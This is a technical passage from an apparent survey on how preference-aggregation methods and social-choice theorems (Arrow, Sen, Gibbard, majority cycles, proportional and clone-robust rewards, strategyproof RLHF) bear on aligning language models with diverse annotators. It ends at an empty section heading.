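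Anonymity also doesn't restrict who is in the pool. Suppose the public is evenly divided on a question but the annotators split 60 to 40. At $\beta = 0.1$, the trained model favours the pool's majority by 58 to 1. Developers who knew the public's split could count each annotator in the minority one and a half times. That would give members of the public an equal say but break anonymity among the annotators, and the developers would need to know which groups matter and who belongs to them.

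### Estimating group sizes from comparisons

Usually nobody records which group each annotator belongs to. In *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues try to represent groups anyway, defining a group as everyone who ranks the same response first. They want each group's favourite to appear roughly in proportion to the group's size. The simplest rule that does this exactly is *random dictatorship*, which picks an annotator at random and returns their top choice.

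Pairwise comparisons don't contain enough information to run it. In one population, a third of people rank *x*, *y*, *z*, a third rank *y*, *x*, *z*, and a third rank *z*, *x*, *y*. In another, two thirds rank *x*, *y*, *z* and one third rank *z*, *y*, *x*. In both, *x* beats *y*, *x* beats *z* and *y* beats *z*, each by two to one. But a third of the first population ranks *y* first, while nobody in the second does.

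The comparisons do set an upper limit on each group. People who rank *x* first prefer it to every rival, so their share $w_x$ of the population can't exceed the support for *x* in its worst head-to-head result:

$$w_x \le u_x = \min_{y \neq x} P(x \text{ beats } y).$$

The proposed policy gives each response a probability proportional to its limit, $\pi(x) = u_x / \sum_z u_z$. In the ambiguous case the limits are 2/3, 1/3 and 1/3, so *x* gets 50% and the other two get 25% each. Every group receives at least three quarters of its proper share, whichever population is real. In the running example the limits are 0.6 for *a*, 0.4 for *b* and 0 for *c*, which equal the shares of first choices.

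The *population-proportional alignment* axiom requires $\pi(x)$ to be at least $\alpha w_x$ for every response $x$, where $\alpha$ is positive and may depend on the profile. The policy satisfies it with $\alpha = 1/\sum_z u_z$, because $u_x$ is never smaller than $w_x$. Developers can calculate this $\alpha$ from their comparison data to see how strong the guarantee is.

The axiom is weak unless $\alpha$ is large. Drawing uniformly from $M$ responses satisfies it with $\alpha = 1/M$, even though that ignores the annotators. In the worst case, no method that uses only comparisons can do much better. If every pair is tied, any policy must give some response a probability of at most $1/M$, and half the population might rank that response first while the other half ranks it last. So no such method can guarantee more than $2/M$ on all profiles. Typical cases look better. In a simulation with 1,000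 annotators and 20 responses, Kim and colleagues found an average guarantee of 0.34, against 0.05 for the uniform draw.

Their other new axiom, *population-bounded manipulability*, limits how probable a group can make its favourite by misreporting its preferences. The limit is $\gamma_1 w + \gamma_2$, where $w$ is the group's share, $\gamma_1$ is positive and the two constants sum to 1, so only a group that includes everybody can make its favourite certain. The policy satisfies this axiom with both constants at 1/2, so a group of 40% cannot raise its favourite's probability above 70%. The exact bound, $u/(u+1-w)$, is often lower. In the running example, that bound is 40% for *b* and 60% for *a*, so neither side can gain by misreporting.

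The two older axioms, monotonicity and Pareto optimality, have short proofs. For monotonicity, if someone moves *x* up, none of its head-to-head results gets worse and no rival's results improve. So $u_x$ can't fall and the other limits can't rise, which means $\pi(x)$ can't fall. For Pareto optimality, if everyone prefers *x* to *y*, the worst result for *y* is zero, so its probability is zero too. The axiom holds only in the weak sense that *y* is never more likely than *x*, because both can have probability zero.

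### What to do with a 51 to 49 split

Proportionality and majority rule are incompatible. *Condorcet consistency* requires a rule to give the Condorcet winner probability 1 whenever such a winner exists. If 51 people prefer *x* and 49 prefer *y*, a Condorcet-consistent rule gives *y* probability 0, which violates proportional alignment for every positive $\alpha$.

Kim and colleagues use a near-tie like this against RLHF and NLHF. Without a penalty for leaving the reference model, both methods give *x* every time, and if two people changed their minds both would switch to *y*. With the penalty and a uniform reference model, the problem shows up in a different place:

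| Prefer *x* | Proportional | DPO, $\beta = 0.1$ | NLHF, $\tau = 0.01$ | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 73% | 100% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | 99.995% | 100% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% | 100% |

At these settings a near-tie still produces a mixture. It is the minority of 40% that almost disappears. (At $\beta = 1$, DPO is exactly proportional for two responses, but not for three: it gave *b* 51% in the running example, where only 40% rank *b* first.)

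Developers who want something in between can use a variant that makes $\pi(x)$ proportional to $u_x e^{\rho u_x}$. The paper calls this parameter $\beta$, but this report uses $\rho$ to avoid confusion with DPO's $\beta$. At $\rho = 0$, the variant is the proportional policy. As $\rho$ grows, the probability of the response with the best worst-case result approaches 1. If there is a Condorcet winner, it is that response, because only a Condorcet winner wins all its head-to-head contests. At $\rho = 9$, a 60% majority gets its response 90% of the time and a 51% majority gets its response only 55% of the time, so the output changes gradually instead of flipping at one half.

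Settling a disagreement by lottery satisfies fewer people than majority rule, but it sometimes gives the minority what it wants. If opinion splits 80 to 20 and the model draws its answer in those proportions without knowing who is asking, a random user gets their preferred response 68% of the time ($0.8^2 + 0.2^2$), compared with 80% under majority rule. This tradeoff seems fair when everyone can live with every likely response and each person asks many times, as with story ideas or film recommendations. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, recommend sampling for creative work of this kind. For highly contested or sensitive questions, they think a neutral answer, or if necessary a refusal, is often safer.

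The lottery works badly when one side finds the other side's answer unacceptable. Suppose 51 people want the model to help with a certain request and 49 think helping would be seriously wrong. A proportional model refuses 49% of the time, but a user who asks five times has a 97% chance of getting help at least once. The objectors get almost nothing they wanted, and supporters are still refused at random. On a moral question with the same split, a user who asked twice would get opposite answers about half the time.

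A third response that both sides could accept would often be better than either side's favorite, but proportionality gives it no weight. Kim and colleagues say that their axiom depends only on first choices. Random dictatorship would likewise never select a compromise that everybody ranks second.

### Proportionality in practice

The first experiment used 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films from MovieLens, a film-rating service. Kim and colleagues drew 100,000 comparisons from these rankings, ran each method, and repeated this 50 times. They measured how often a method's choice beat a film drawn at random, and how small a fraction of its proper share the worst-served group received:

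| | Win rate | Share received by the worst-served group |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF | 77.8% | 0 |
| NLHF | 77.1% | 0 |
| Proportional, $\rho = 0$ | 59.9% | 0.49 |
| Proportional, large $\rho$ | 77.8% | 0 |

The limits $u$ averaged 0.189, which implies a guarantee of about 0.26, so the actual result was nearly twice as good. Misreporting by a single group raised the probability of its favourite by 0.061 on average under RLHF and 0.012 under NLHF, but by less than 0.001 under the proportional method at $\rho = 1$.

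The results for language models are less convincing. The team trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model, on questions about favourite colours, with ten possible answers and 1,000 simulated annotators. The worst-served group received 0.088 of its share at $\rho = 0$ and almost nothing under DPO. A model that ignored the annotators and named a colour uniformly at random would have been more proportional, with a score of at least 0.1.

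Next they used 52,000 instructions and two simulated groups making up 80% and 20% of the population. When the groups preferred different styles, friendly or unfriendly, the worst-served group received 0.50 of its share, against 0.38 under DPO. When the groups differed in expertise, the figures were 0.14 and 0.13. Kim and colleagues partly blame noise from GPT-4.1, which sorted the outputs into groups, and call the experiments initial evidence. The guarantee holds for the formula, but how far it holds for a trained network is an open question.

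The formula also has a weakness. In the earlier example, 51 annotators prefer *x* and 49 prefer *y*. If a paraphrase of *y* is added and annotators divide evenly between the two versions, the limits are 0.51, 0.49 and 0.49. The policy then gives *x* only 34% and the two versions of the minority's answer a combined 66%. No method can distinguish a paraphrase from a compromise by the votes alone, because a compromise that everyone ranks second would produce almost the same comparisons. The method also needs information about which responses resemble each other.

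### Near-duplicate responses

Language models tend to give one substantive answer in many wordings. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) shows that such near-duplicates can change how the standard reward fit ranks the other responses. In its example, *x* beats *y* by 64 to 36, *y* beats *z* by 64 to 36, and *z* beats *x* by 55 to 45. The Borda scores are 109 for *x*, 100 for *y* and 91 for *z*, so the fit puts *x* first. Adding an exact copy of *z* gives *y* another 64 points and *x* only 45, so *y* moves ahead of *x* by 164 to 154, even though nobody's opinion has changed.

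Copies can also help the response they resemble. In the running example, *b* leads *a* by 140 to 120. If the data contain three paraphrases of *a* as well, and annotators split evenly between any two of the four versions, each version scores 270 and *b* scores 260.

Developers can merge exact copies before training, but there is no natural threshold for when paraphrases count as duplicates. Procaccia and colleagues therefore ask for *robustness to approximate clones*. If a new response is close enough to an existing one, the two must get nearly the same reward, and adding the new one may change existing rewards only slightly. They assume there is enough data to show the population's true win rates, because otherwise comparisons with a near-copy could provide new information.

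Their correction gives each response a weight $w(x)$, the fraction of the space of possible responses that lies closer to *x* than to any other response in the data. Distances come from an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text. Training then minimises

$$-\sum_{x,y} w(x)\,w(y)\,P(x \text{ beats } y)\,\log\frac{s(x)}{s(x)+s(y)} \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_x w(x)\,r(x)^2,$$

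where the last term, with a positive $\lambda$, keeps the rewards finite. If *z* and its copy share one response's weight, beating both earns no more than beating *z* did before, and *x* stays first. When the responses are spread evenly, all the weights are equal and the rewards are the same as in the ordinary regularised fit.

For example, if three responses sit at corners of a square, (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1), their weights are 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a near-copy at (0.9, 1) of the last response changes the first two weights only slightly, to 0.34 and 0.24. The weight of the response at (1, 1) falls to 0.025 and the copy gets 0.395, but their total, 0.42, is close to the old 0.375.

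The proof turns the old fitting problem into the new one in three steps:

1. Adjust the old weights to the values they will have after the copy arrives. If the copy is at distance $\varepsilon$ from the original, this changes the loss by an amount of order $\varepsilon$.
2. Split the original into two identical responses that share its weight. This changes no reward.
3. Give the copy its own win rates. Preferences vary gradually with distance, by assumption, so this also changes the loss by an amount of order $\varepsilon$.

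The penalty makes the loss curve upwards in every direction, so a small change in the loss can't move its lowest point far. The rewards shift by at most order $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$.

To test this on text, Procaccia and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write descriptions of Paris that focused on food, art or romance. The same model then judged pairs of descriptions while playing three types of visitor, whose tastes formed a cycle like the one between *x*, *y* and *z*. A second dataset added descriptions focused on restaurants, which were near-duplicates of the food ones. Each dataset had 1,000 comparisons. When neural networks learned the standard rewards, the theme with the highest average reward was romance in the first dataset and art in the second. With the weighted loss, the averages were about the same in both datasets.

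The experiment shows that the effect still occurs in a neural network trained on ordinary text, with each description judged only once. It can't show how common the effect is, because the researchers chose the visitors' tastes to produce it. They acknowledge that answers to a plain request to describe Paris might be more balanced.

The guarantee also depends on the embedding. Halpern and colleagues observe in their survey that developers no longer have to detect duplicates but must specify when two responses count as close. Two medical answers that differ by the word "not" may have similar embeddings, though nobody would value them equally, and this breaks the assumption that preferences change gradually. The weights are also larger for isolated responses. A bizarre answer far from all the others represents a large region of the space, so beating it counts heavily.

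Maximal lotteries handle exact copies without weights, but according to the survey, approximate copies can change the lottery no matter how similar they are. If a bare majority prefers one of two paraphrases, that one can take all the probability the pair would have shared. This hardly matters if the two mean the same thing.

### Strength of feeling

No choice of weights can make the rewards reliably reflect how strongly people feel. Procaccia and colleagues prove that for any method and any error bound, some population's average reward differs from the method's output by more than that bound. This is true even with only two responses and two equally common types of annotator.

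In one population, everyone gives *b* a reward of $\log 2$ and *a* a reward of 0, so by the Bradley-Terry formula *a* wins a third of the time. In another population, half the people give *b* a strength of a million against 1 for *a*, so they practically always pick *b*. The other half mildly prefer *a* and pick it two thirds of the time, so *a* again wins a third of all comparisons. But the average reward advantage of *b* is about 0.69 in the first population and 6.6 in the second, and it grows without limit as the preference of those who favor *b* gets stronger. The two populations produce identical data, so any method gives them the same rewards and must be badly wrong about at least one.

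Once an annotator picks the same response every time, a stronger preference doesn't change the data. The resulting error can be unlimited only if rewards are unlimited. The theory of distortion assumes that rewards lie in a fixed range, which bounds the possible error.

### Several reward models instead of one

Every method so far produces a single reward or policy. Halpern and colleagues instead train a small set of reward models, each with its own ranking of the responses and its own weight. They aim for *pairwise calibration*, which means that if 70% of annotators prefer *x* to *y*, models with 70% of the total weight should too. They measure the error as the average squared difference between the share of annotators and the share of model weight. The method doesn't need annotators' names or predefined groups, but it needs the vote shares, which are missing from many datasets because only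 the majority preference was recorded.

A perfectly calibrated set always exists, since we could give each annotator their own model. Finding one from vote shares is computationally intractable (NP-hard), even for a single prompt. Approximate calibration needs few models, however large the population is. If we drew $k$ annotators at random and used their rankings, the expected squared error on any pair would be at most $1/(4k)$, as in an opinion poll. So some set of 25 models has an average squared error of at most 0.01, which is a typical gap of at most ten percentage points.

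In practice, Halpern and colleagues train the models one after another. The first model learns the vote shares, and each later one learns what the existing set still gets wrong. The procedure readjusts the weights after every step. They built sets of eight models from Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, on four datasets, one of which used model-generated scores instead of human judgments. On new prompts, sets of two to four models were better calibrated than any single ranking could be, and the gains tapered off at about six.

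A single ranking is easy to beat on squared error. In MultiPref, the most divided of the four datasets, the average majority is 63%. On a pair with that split, a single ranking at best predicts 100% for the majority response, for a squared error of 0.137. Two models that always contradicted each other would predict 50%, for an error of 0.017, without representing anyone's outlook. The researchers also found that their models rank responses differently from one another, but those rankings need not correspond to viewpoints that real people hold.

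The vote shares couldn't settle that either. Each of the two populations that Kim and colleagues could not tell apart would supply a perfectly calibrated set of models for the other. Only one of these sets has a model that ranks *y* first, so a calibrated set can omit a third of the population's first choices. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that calibration on pairs doesn't carry over to choices among three or more responses, and that recovering those choices would take richer data, such as rankings.

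A calibrated set may also include a model with extreme views. Halpern and colleagues prove that developers can drop models that disagree with people unusually often without losing much calibration. Dropping these models deliberately gives some annotators less weight, and the theorem helps mainly where people already agree. In MultiPref, even the best single model would disagree with a random annotator at least 37% of the time. Under the theorem, a model is an outlier only if its disagreement rate is more than twice the best model's, so a model could disagree with people on 70% of pairs and not be an outlier.

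Developers with several models can avoid the lottery by showing users a range of answers, combining the answers into one statement, or letting each user choose a model. In a 51 to 49 split over writing style, user choice could give everyone what they prefer, while a lottery would satisfy only about half. If the split is over whether the model should refuse a request, user choice doesn't help the 49 who want it to refuse, because they object to anyone getting the answer.

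## Where do the impossibility theorems apply?

The failures described so far occur in particular training methods, and another method might avoid them. An impossibility theorem shows that no method meeting its conditions can avoid a certain failure, so its relevance depends on whether real training pipelines meet those conditions.

### Arrow's theorem for responses

Kenneth Arrow's theorem covers rules that combine the preferences of two or more people over three or more alternatives. If the people are annotators and the alternatives are responses to one prompt, it has these conditions:

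- *Unrestricted preferences*: the rule gives a result for every profile, however the annotators rank the responses.
- *Rankings only*: the rule uses each annotator's order of the responses and nothing about how strongly they feel.
- *A single collective ranking*: if the output puts *x* above *y* and *y* above *z*, it also puts *x* above *z*. A reward model always meets this condition, because its rewards are numbers.
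- *Pareto optimality*: the output respects every unanimous preference.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives* (IIA): the collective order of *x* and *y* depends only on how each annotator orders those two.
- *No dictator*: no annotator's strict preferences always become the collective ones.

No rule can meet all of these conditions. Majority voting on each pair meets all but one. It can fail to produce a ranking, because majorities can form a cycle. Livson and Prokopenko (2025), in *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox*, prove that every rule that meets the other conditions has some profile on which its collective preference runs in a cycle through all the alternatives, so none comes out on top.

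Finding a good response matters more for a language model than ranking every response, but dropping the requirement for a full ranking does little to avoid the impossibility. Conitzer and colleagues point out that a similar theorem holds for rules that pick a single winner, or even a set of acceptable alternatives.

Bradley-Terry training violates IIA, which is why removing *c* from the running example puts *a* ahead of *b*. Strictly, Arrow's condition compares two profiles over the same responses, but the training violates it in that form too. Suppose 30 of the 40 annotators who rank *b*, *c*, *a* switch to *b*, *a*, *c*. The Borda score of *a* rises from 120 to 150 while *b* stays at 140, so *a* moves into first place even though no annotator has changed their ranking of *a* relative to *b*.

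### Do the theorems rule out democratic alignment?

Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, applied Arrow's theorem to RLHF and drew strong policy conclusions, including that no unique voting rule lets developers train a model through RLHF while treating all annotators equally. The theorem doesn't imply this, because Borda's rule treats everyone equally and avoids dictatorship by violating IIA. Mishra's list of axioms also omits unrestricted preferences, without which the theorem is false.

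Mishra's own example supports the weaker claim that different voting rules can pick different winners from the same ballots, as the earlier example with 23 voters also showed. Two developers with the same annotators could therefore end up with different models. Mishra recommends that developers publish their voting rule in the model card, the document that describes a released model. This is a sensible proposal, and the disagreement between reasonable rules is enough to justify it.

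Mishra's second argument uses a theorem that Amartya Sen proved in 1970. Suppose at least two people each have a private matter that they alone should decide, such as the colour of their own walls. No rule can guarantee this and also respect every unanimous preference on every profile. Mishra concludes that any model trained with RLHF will be "misaligned with every user in some dimension". But Sen's theorem shows only that *some* profiles create a conflict, and Mishra's illustration isn't one of them. Two annotators rank three statements about a political party:

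| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator A | neutral | "fascist" | "not fascist" |
| Annotator B | "not fascist" | neutral | "fascist" |

Mishra lets B decide between "not fascist" and the neutral statement, and ranks the neutral statement above "fascist", as both annotators do. The result is B's own ranking, which contains no contradiction and doesn't override any preference the annotators share.

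Sen's problem arises only when people care about each other's private matters. If everyone cares only about their own walls, they can all paint them as they like without objection. A model that answers each user separately can avoid the problem in the same way, except where some users object to what others are told.

### Why no reward can represent a cycle

If majorities prefer *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x*, a reward that agreed with all three would need $r(x) > r(y) > r(z) > r(x)$, which is impossible. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves that if there are no ties and no cycles, some reward agrees with every majority. Bradley-Terry training may still not find that reward, as the running example showed.

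We can find out whether a set of responses contains a cycle by checking every group of three. Suppose a longer cycle begins with *x* beating *y* and *y* beating *z*. If *z* beats *x*, these three form a cycle. If *x* beats *z*, dropping *y* leaves a cycle one step shorter. Repeating this eventually leaves a cycle of three.

### How likely are cycles?

Where the impossibility theorems apply depends heavily on what one assumes about the annotators. Liu and colleagues first assume *impartial culture*, meaning that each annotator independently draws a ranking at random, with all rankings equally likely. With at least three annotators and $n$ responses, the probability of a cycle is then at least $1 - c_1e^{-c_2n}$ for some positive constants $c_1$ and $c_2$, so it approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of responses grows.

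Three annotators can rank three responses in 216 combinations, and 12 of these (5.6%) give a majority cycle. A hundred responses can be split into 33 separate groups of three, and under impartial culture each group has an independent 5.6% chance of a cycle. The probability that at least one of these groups has a cycle is about 85%, and counting overlapping groups would raise it further.

Real annotators don't rank at random, so Liu and colleagues also use the *Luce model*. Each response has a weight, and each annotator fills the ranking from the top, choosing among the remaining responses with probabilities proportional to their weights. The exponential result still holds if the weights stay between two fixed positive limits, but the constants now depend on those limits and on the number of annotators. The weights matter a lot for small sets. With three annotators and three responses weighted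 9, 3 and 1, the chance of a cycle is 0.8%, about a seventh of the chance with equal weights.

A cycle among some of the responses can also be harmless. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, three responses form a cycle but a fourth beats all of them, so there is still an obvious winner. They therefore also study the probability that a Condorcet winner exists. Under either assumption, this probability goes to zero as responses are added, but much more slowly, at roughly $n^{-1/2}$ for three annotators and $n^{-8/9}$ for 17.

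There is little evidence from real annotators. Liu and colleagues cite a real cycle reported by Peter Kurrild-Klitgaard in 2001, but one example doesn't show how often cycles occur. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) built four test sets, each with 216 to 363 cyclic cases, from a dataset that rates responses on criteria such as honesty and helpfulness. The researchers chose these cases because they were cyclic, and the conflicts were between criteria, not between people. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) treats performance metrics as voters and finds at least one cycle among language models in 51 of the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark. None of these works measures how often majorities of human annotators form a cycle on ordinary prompts. That would require data in which several people judge all the same pairs, as in CoVal.

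Developers who use a language model as the labeller still face the problem. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) reports that a single model's repeated choices can form a cycle, and attributes such cycles to a mixture of several orderings, each internally consistent. One model's choices can therefore conflict in the same way as the votes of a small group of people.

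### Richer features can expose a conflict

A reward model sees a response only through its features, so it can overlook a conflict among annotators by failing to tell the responses apart. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* splits the error of a reward model accordingly:

$$\mathcal{L}(r) - \mathcal{L}^* = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p_\phi)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(p_\phi\,\|\,p_r)\big].$$

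The left side is the model's loss minus the lowest loss possible with perfect knowledge of the annotators. For each pair of responses, $p$ is the true share of annotators who prefer the first, $p_\phi$ is the average of $p$ over all pairs with the same features, and $p_r$ is the share that the reward predicts. The first term on the right is the *embedding loss*, which comes from the information that the features discard. The second is the *agreement cost*, which remains because the reward has to give every response a single number.

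Suppose *x* beats *y*, *y* beats *z* and *z* beats *x*, each by two to one, and the three responses have features (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). A reward model that uses only the first feature must give *x* and *z* the same reward, so it predicts an even split between them. A model that uses both features can give all three responses different rewards, but it still can't match the annotators, because that would require a reward gap of $\log 2$ at each step around the cycle and the three gaps must add up to zero. Its best fit gives all three responses the same reward.

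The total error is about 0.057 per comparison with either one or two features. It is all embedding loss with one feature and all agreement cost with two.

The paper tested the decomposition on simulated preferences and on three real datasets: Jester (ratings of jokes), Sushi (rankings of types of sushi) and MT-Bench (judgments of chatbot answers). With more features, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose. The total was often lowest at an intermediate number of features. According to the paper, this suggests that richer features can do harm.

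However, if the richer set of features contains all the information in the smaller one, the lowest achievable error can't go up, because the reward model can ignore the additions. An increase in the total must come from another source, such as imperfect fitting, limits on the rewards, or features that aren't nested in this way. The decomposition does establish that better features can't remove the agreement cost.

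The agreement cost also doesn't measure how common cycles are. If annotators prefer *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *x* to *z*, each by two to one, there is no cycle, but the fit still can't match all three results. Matching the first two puts a gap of $2\log 2$ between *x* and *z*, while the third requires a gap of $\log 2$.

### Four ways out and their costs

**Random outputs.** Maura-Rivero and colleagues recommend maximal lotteries partly because of Arrow's theorem, and describe them as the only probabilistic voting system that circumvents it. The method holds majority votes between lotteries over responses instead of between single responses. The result of each vote depends only on the responses in the two lotteries, which preserves a form of IIA. These votes can still form cycles, so there is no collective ranking, but there is always at least one lottery that no other lottery beats.

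This form of IIA is weak, because removing one option can still change how the maximal lottery divides probability between the others. In Maura-Rivero and colleagues' experiment, removing an irrelevant colour left the model's output unchanged, but that population had a Condorcet winner. In the cyclic profile used earlier to show that NLHF can penalise support, the maximal lottery gives *x* and *y* 37.5% each and *z* 25%, but it gives *x* 100% once *z* is removed.

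Randomising does not protect minorities in general either. Liu and colleagues prove that, without ties, NLHF with no penalty mixes responses exactly when there is no Condorcet winner. They present this as a way to preserve minority preferences, but a bare majority can still get its preferred response every time, as the 51 to 49 split showed.

**Restricted preferences.** Duncan Black showed in 1948 that majority cycles disappear if preferences are *single-peaked*. Preferences are single-peaked if the responses lie along one line, such as from most cautious to most direct, and each annotator likes a response less the farther it is from their favourite in either direction. The running example fits this pattern, with the responses in the order *a*, *b*, *c*. Bradley-Terry training still ranks *b* first, so developers would also have to switch to a rule that uses the pattern.

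The guarantee no longer holds when more than one quality matters. Suppose *x*, *y* and *z* score (3, 1, 2), (2, 3, 1) and (1, 2, 3) for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and each of three annotators cares about a different quality. A majority then prefers *x* to *y*, another prefers *y* to *z*, and a third prefers *z* to *x*. This cycle arises even though each annotator judges by a weighted sum of the features, as Ge and colleagues assume.

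**Strength of preference.** Conitzer and colleagues note that social choice theory also studies ratings and other information about how strongly people prefer an option. Suppose the 60 annotators who prefer *a* rate *a* at 10, *b* at 9 and *c* at 0, and the other 40 rate *a* at 0, *b* at 10 and *c* at 5. Then *b* beats *a* by 940 points to 600, and changing the ratings of *c* would not affect either total.

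This works only if one person's 9 means the same as another's. Sen proved that Arrow's impossibility returns when ratings can't be compared between people. Stretching everyone's ratings to run from 0 to 10 doesn't solve the problem. Without *c*, *b* would be the lowest-rated response among the 60, so their rating of it would drop from 9 to 0 and *a* would win by 600 to 400. The 60 could get the same result by exaggerating their dislike of *b*.

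If each user gets a model trained on their own preferences, there is nothing to aggregate. Mishra recommends a version of this, with models for specific groups or tasks, but each group still has to settle its internal disagreements. Separate models also need much more data per person, and what no model may do for anyone must still be decided collectively.

### Annotators who misreport

A rule is *strategyproof* if nobody can get a better result by misreporting their preferences. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that if at least three alternatives can win, every deterministic strategyproof rule is a dictatorship. Gibbard later showed that allowing lotteries adds few strategyproof rules. A strategyproof lottery must be a random mixture, such as random dictatorship, of rules that each depend on one person's ballot or choose between only two fixed alternatives.

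*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) extends this to RLHF by treating the training algorithm as a voting rule. It proves that any strategyproof algorithm must do badly for its annotators in the worst case, and that the loss grows with the number of annotators. It also shows that two existing methods for diverse annotators are not strategyproof.

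In one example from Kleine Buening and colleagues, a method estimates each annotator's feature weights and picks the response with the highest total reward. Annotator 1 cares only about the first feature, with weights (1, 0), and annotator 2 cares only about the second, with weights (0, 1). Response *a* has features (0.5, 0.5), and *b* has (0.75, 0). If both annotators are honest, *a* wins with a total of 1 to 0.75, and annotator 1 gets 0.5. If annotator 1 pretends to dislike the second feature by answering as if their weights were (1, −1), the weights add up to (1, 0) and *b* wins. Annotator 1 then gets 0.75, and annotator 2 gets nothing. The researchers prove that in the worst case, a single annotator can ruin the result almost completely by pretending to have strong views on a feature that nobody really cares about.

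Their remedy replaces the sum with a median. The algorithm estimates each annotator's weights, takes the median weight for each feature, and allows for uncertainty by choosing the policy with the best worst case. Suppose a third annotator also has weights (0, 1), and annotator 1 claims to have (1, −2). The sum would be (1, 0), so *b* would win again. The median is (0, 1), as it would be if annotator 1 were honest, so *a* wins. Exaggerating a weight that is already above or below the median doesn't move the median.

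This makes the method approximately strategyproof. With $d$ features and $n$ comparisons per annotator, the possible gain from lying shrinks in proportion to $\sqrt{d/n}$, as long as each annotator's comparisons cover the range of possible policies well. As the numbers of annotators and comparisons grow, the policy also approaches the one with the highest average reward.

These guarantees avoid the impossibility by adding assumptions. The most demanding assumption is that the model can adjust each feature without affecting the others. Each feature can then be decided separately along a line, where medians are known to work. The assumption fails if greater helpfulness sometimes reduces harmlessness. The median also has to be close to the average, which it won't be if a minority cares far more than everyone else.

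### What a different game could achieve

In NLHF's game, each player's payoff depends on the share $t$ of annotators who prefer its response. In *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025) ask which other payoffs would keep the game's good properties. They replace $t$ with a payoff $\Psi(t)$ and omit the penalty for departing from the reference model.

The game always selects the Condorcet winner, when there is one, if and only if every losing share has a lower payoff than a tie and no winning share does. The size of the payoff doesn't matter, so a preference model with inaccurate percentages is good enough if it gets every majority right. If there is no Condorcet winner, the natural requirement is *Smith consistency*, which means using only responses from the *Smith set*, the smallest group of responses that all beat every response outside it. For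 payoffs that are continuous around a tie, Smith consistency also requires that a win raise the payoff as much as the corresponding loss lowers it, or $\Psi(t) + \Psi(1-t) = 2\Psi(1/2)$. Some preference models used in practice don't guarantee this, because their predicted chances that *x* beats *y* and that *y* beats *x* may not add up to 1.

Shi and colleagues' impossibility result concerns *preference matching*, where the model should give responses in proportions that reflect the diversity of preferences. They prove that no smooth payoff can guarantee a unique equilibrium with the target proportions, even if preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly.

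The theorem assumes there is no penalty, and adding one can change the result. If the Bradley-Terry model holds and the payoff is $\log(t/(1-t))$, then with a uniform reference model and a penalty weight of 1, each player's best strategy is to give responses in proportion to their strengths, which is the target. Real pipelines have a penalty, so the theorem doesn't rule out matching the target for them. But they still miss it, because their reference models are far from uniform and their penalty weights are usually much smaller than 1.

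### Which theorems bind deployed pipelines?

The result about cycles applies to any pipeline with a single reward model. Wherever majority preferences form a cycle, the reward is inconsistent with at least one of them, and neither more data nor better features will change that.

Arrow's theorem applies to the same pipelines. The reward model ranks the responses to each prompt, annotators may rank them in any order, and no developer wants one annotator to dictate the ranking. The pipeline must therefore violate Pareto optimality or IIA on some profile, and a Bradley-Terry fit with shared weights can violate both. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* notes that the alternatives in alignment are settings of a model's parameters, not items on a short list. People's preferences over whole models may well be too structured for Arrow's theorem to apply. But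 the theorem still applies to the reward model, which ranks responses one prompt at a time.

The theorems on strategic voting also apply formally, since no standard method is a random mixture of the kind Gibbard described. In practice, as with Borda's rule, strategic voting is a greater risk in public consultations than among paid annotators.

The other results depend on conditions that many pipelines don't meet. Sen's conflict arises only if everybody gets the same answer or users object to each other's answers. The theorem that no linear rule can guarantee Pareto optimality from majorities alone applies only if developers discard the vote counts. Preference matching is impossible only in games without a penalty. Liu and colleagues' result that cycles are nearly certain requires many responses of broadly similar appeal. A large batch of samples from one model may meet that condition, but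 a comparison between a good answer and a bad one doesn't.

An and Du's objection to universal guarantees applies to Arrow's theorem, which proves that a bad preference profile exists but doesn't show how often one occurs. Liu and colleagues give probabilities, but they derive them from assumed distributions. Until someone measures how often the majority preferences of real annotators form cycles, nobody can tell whether a single reward contradicts a majority on one prompt in ten or one in a thousand.

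## Do methods that satisfy more axioms leave people better off?

Methods that satisfy more axioms don't reliably leave people better off. DPO never makes a response less likely when annotators rank it higher, but in the worst case it delivers a small fraction of the average benefit that people could have had. NLHF can penalise a response for gaining support, yet no method has a better worst-case guarantee. Gölz and colleagues established these results using *distortion*, which measures how much average utility a method loses, whereas an axiom only separates the methods that satisfy it from those that don't.

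### From utilities to choices

Gölz and colleagues start from what people value and work forward to what a method can learn:

1. Each user has a utility between 0 and 1 for every response to a prompt. Users may disagree in any way.
2. Annotators are a random sample of the users. An annotator with utilities $u$ picks $x$ over $y$ with probability $1/(1+e^{-\kappa(u(x)-u(y))})$, where $\kappa$ is the *choice sharpness*.
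3. The method sees unlimited comparisons but no utilities, and gives each response a probability.
4. The loss is the highest achievable average utility divided by the average utility that the method delivers. Distortion is the largest loss over all populations.

This applies the Bradley-Terry model to each person separately, so it doesn't treat disagreement between people as noise around a shared view. At $\kappa = 4.6$, a person picks the better of two responses 99% of the time when their values differ by 1, 91% when they differ by 0.5, and 61% when they differ by 0.1. Choices carry some information about how much people care, but doubling a large gap hardly changes them.

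### The loss that no method can avoid

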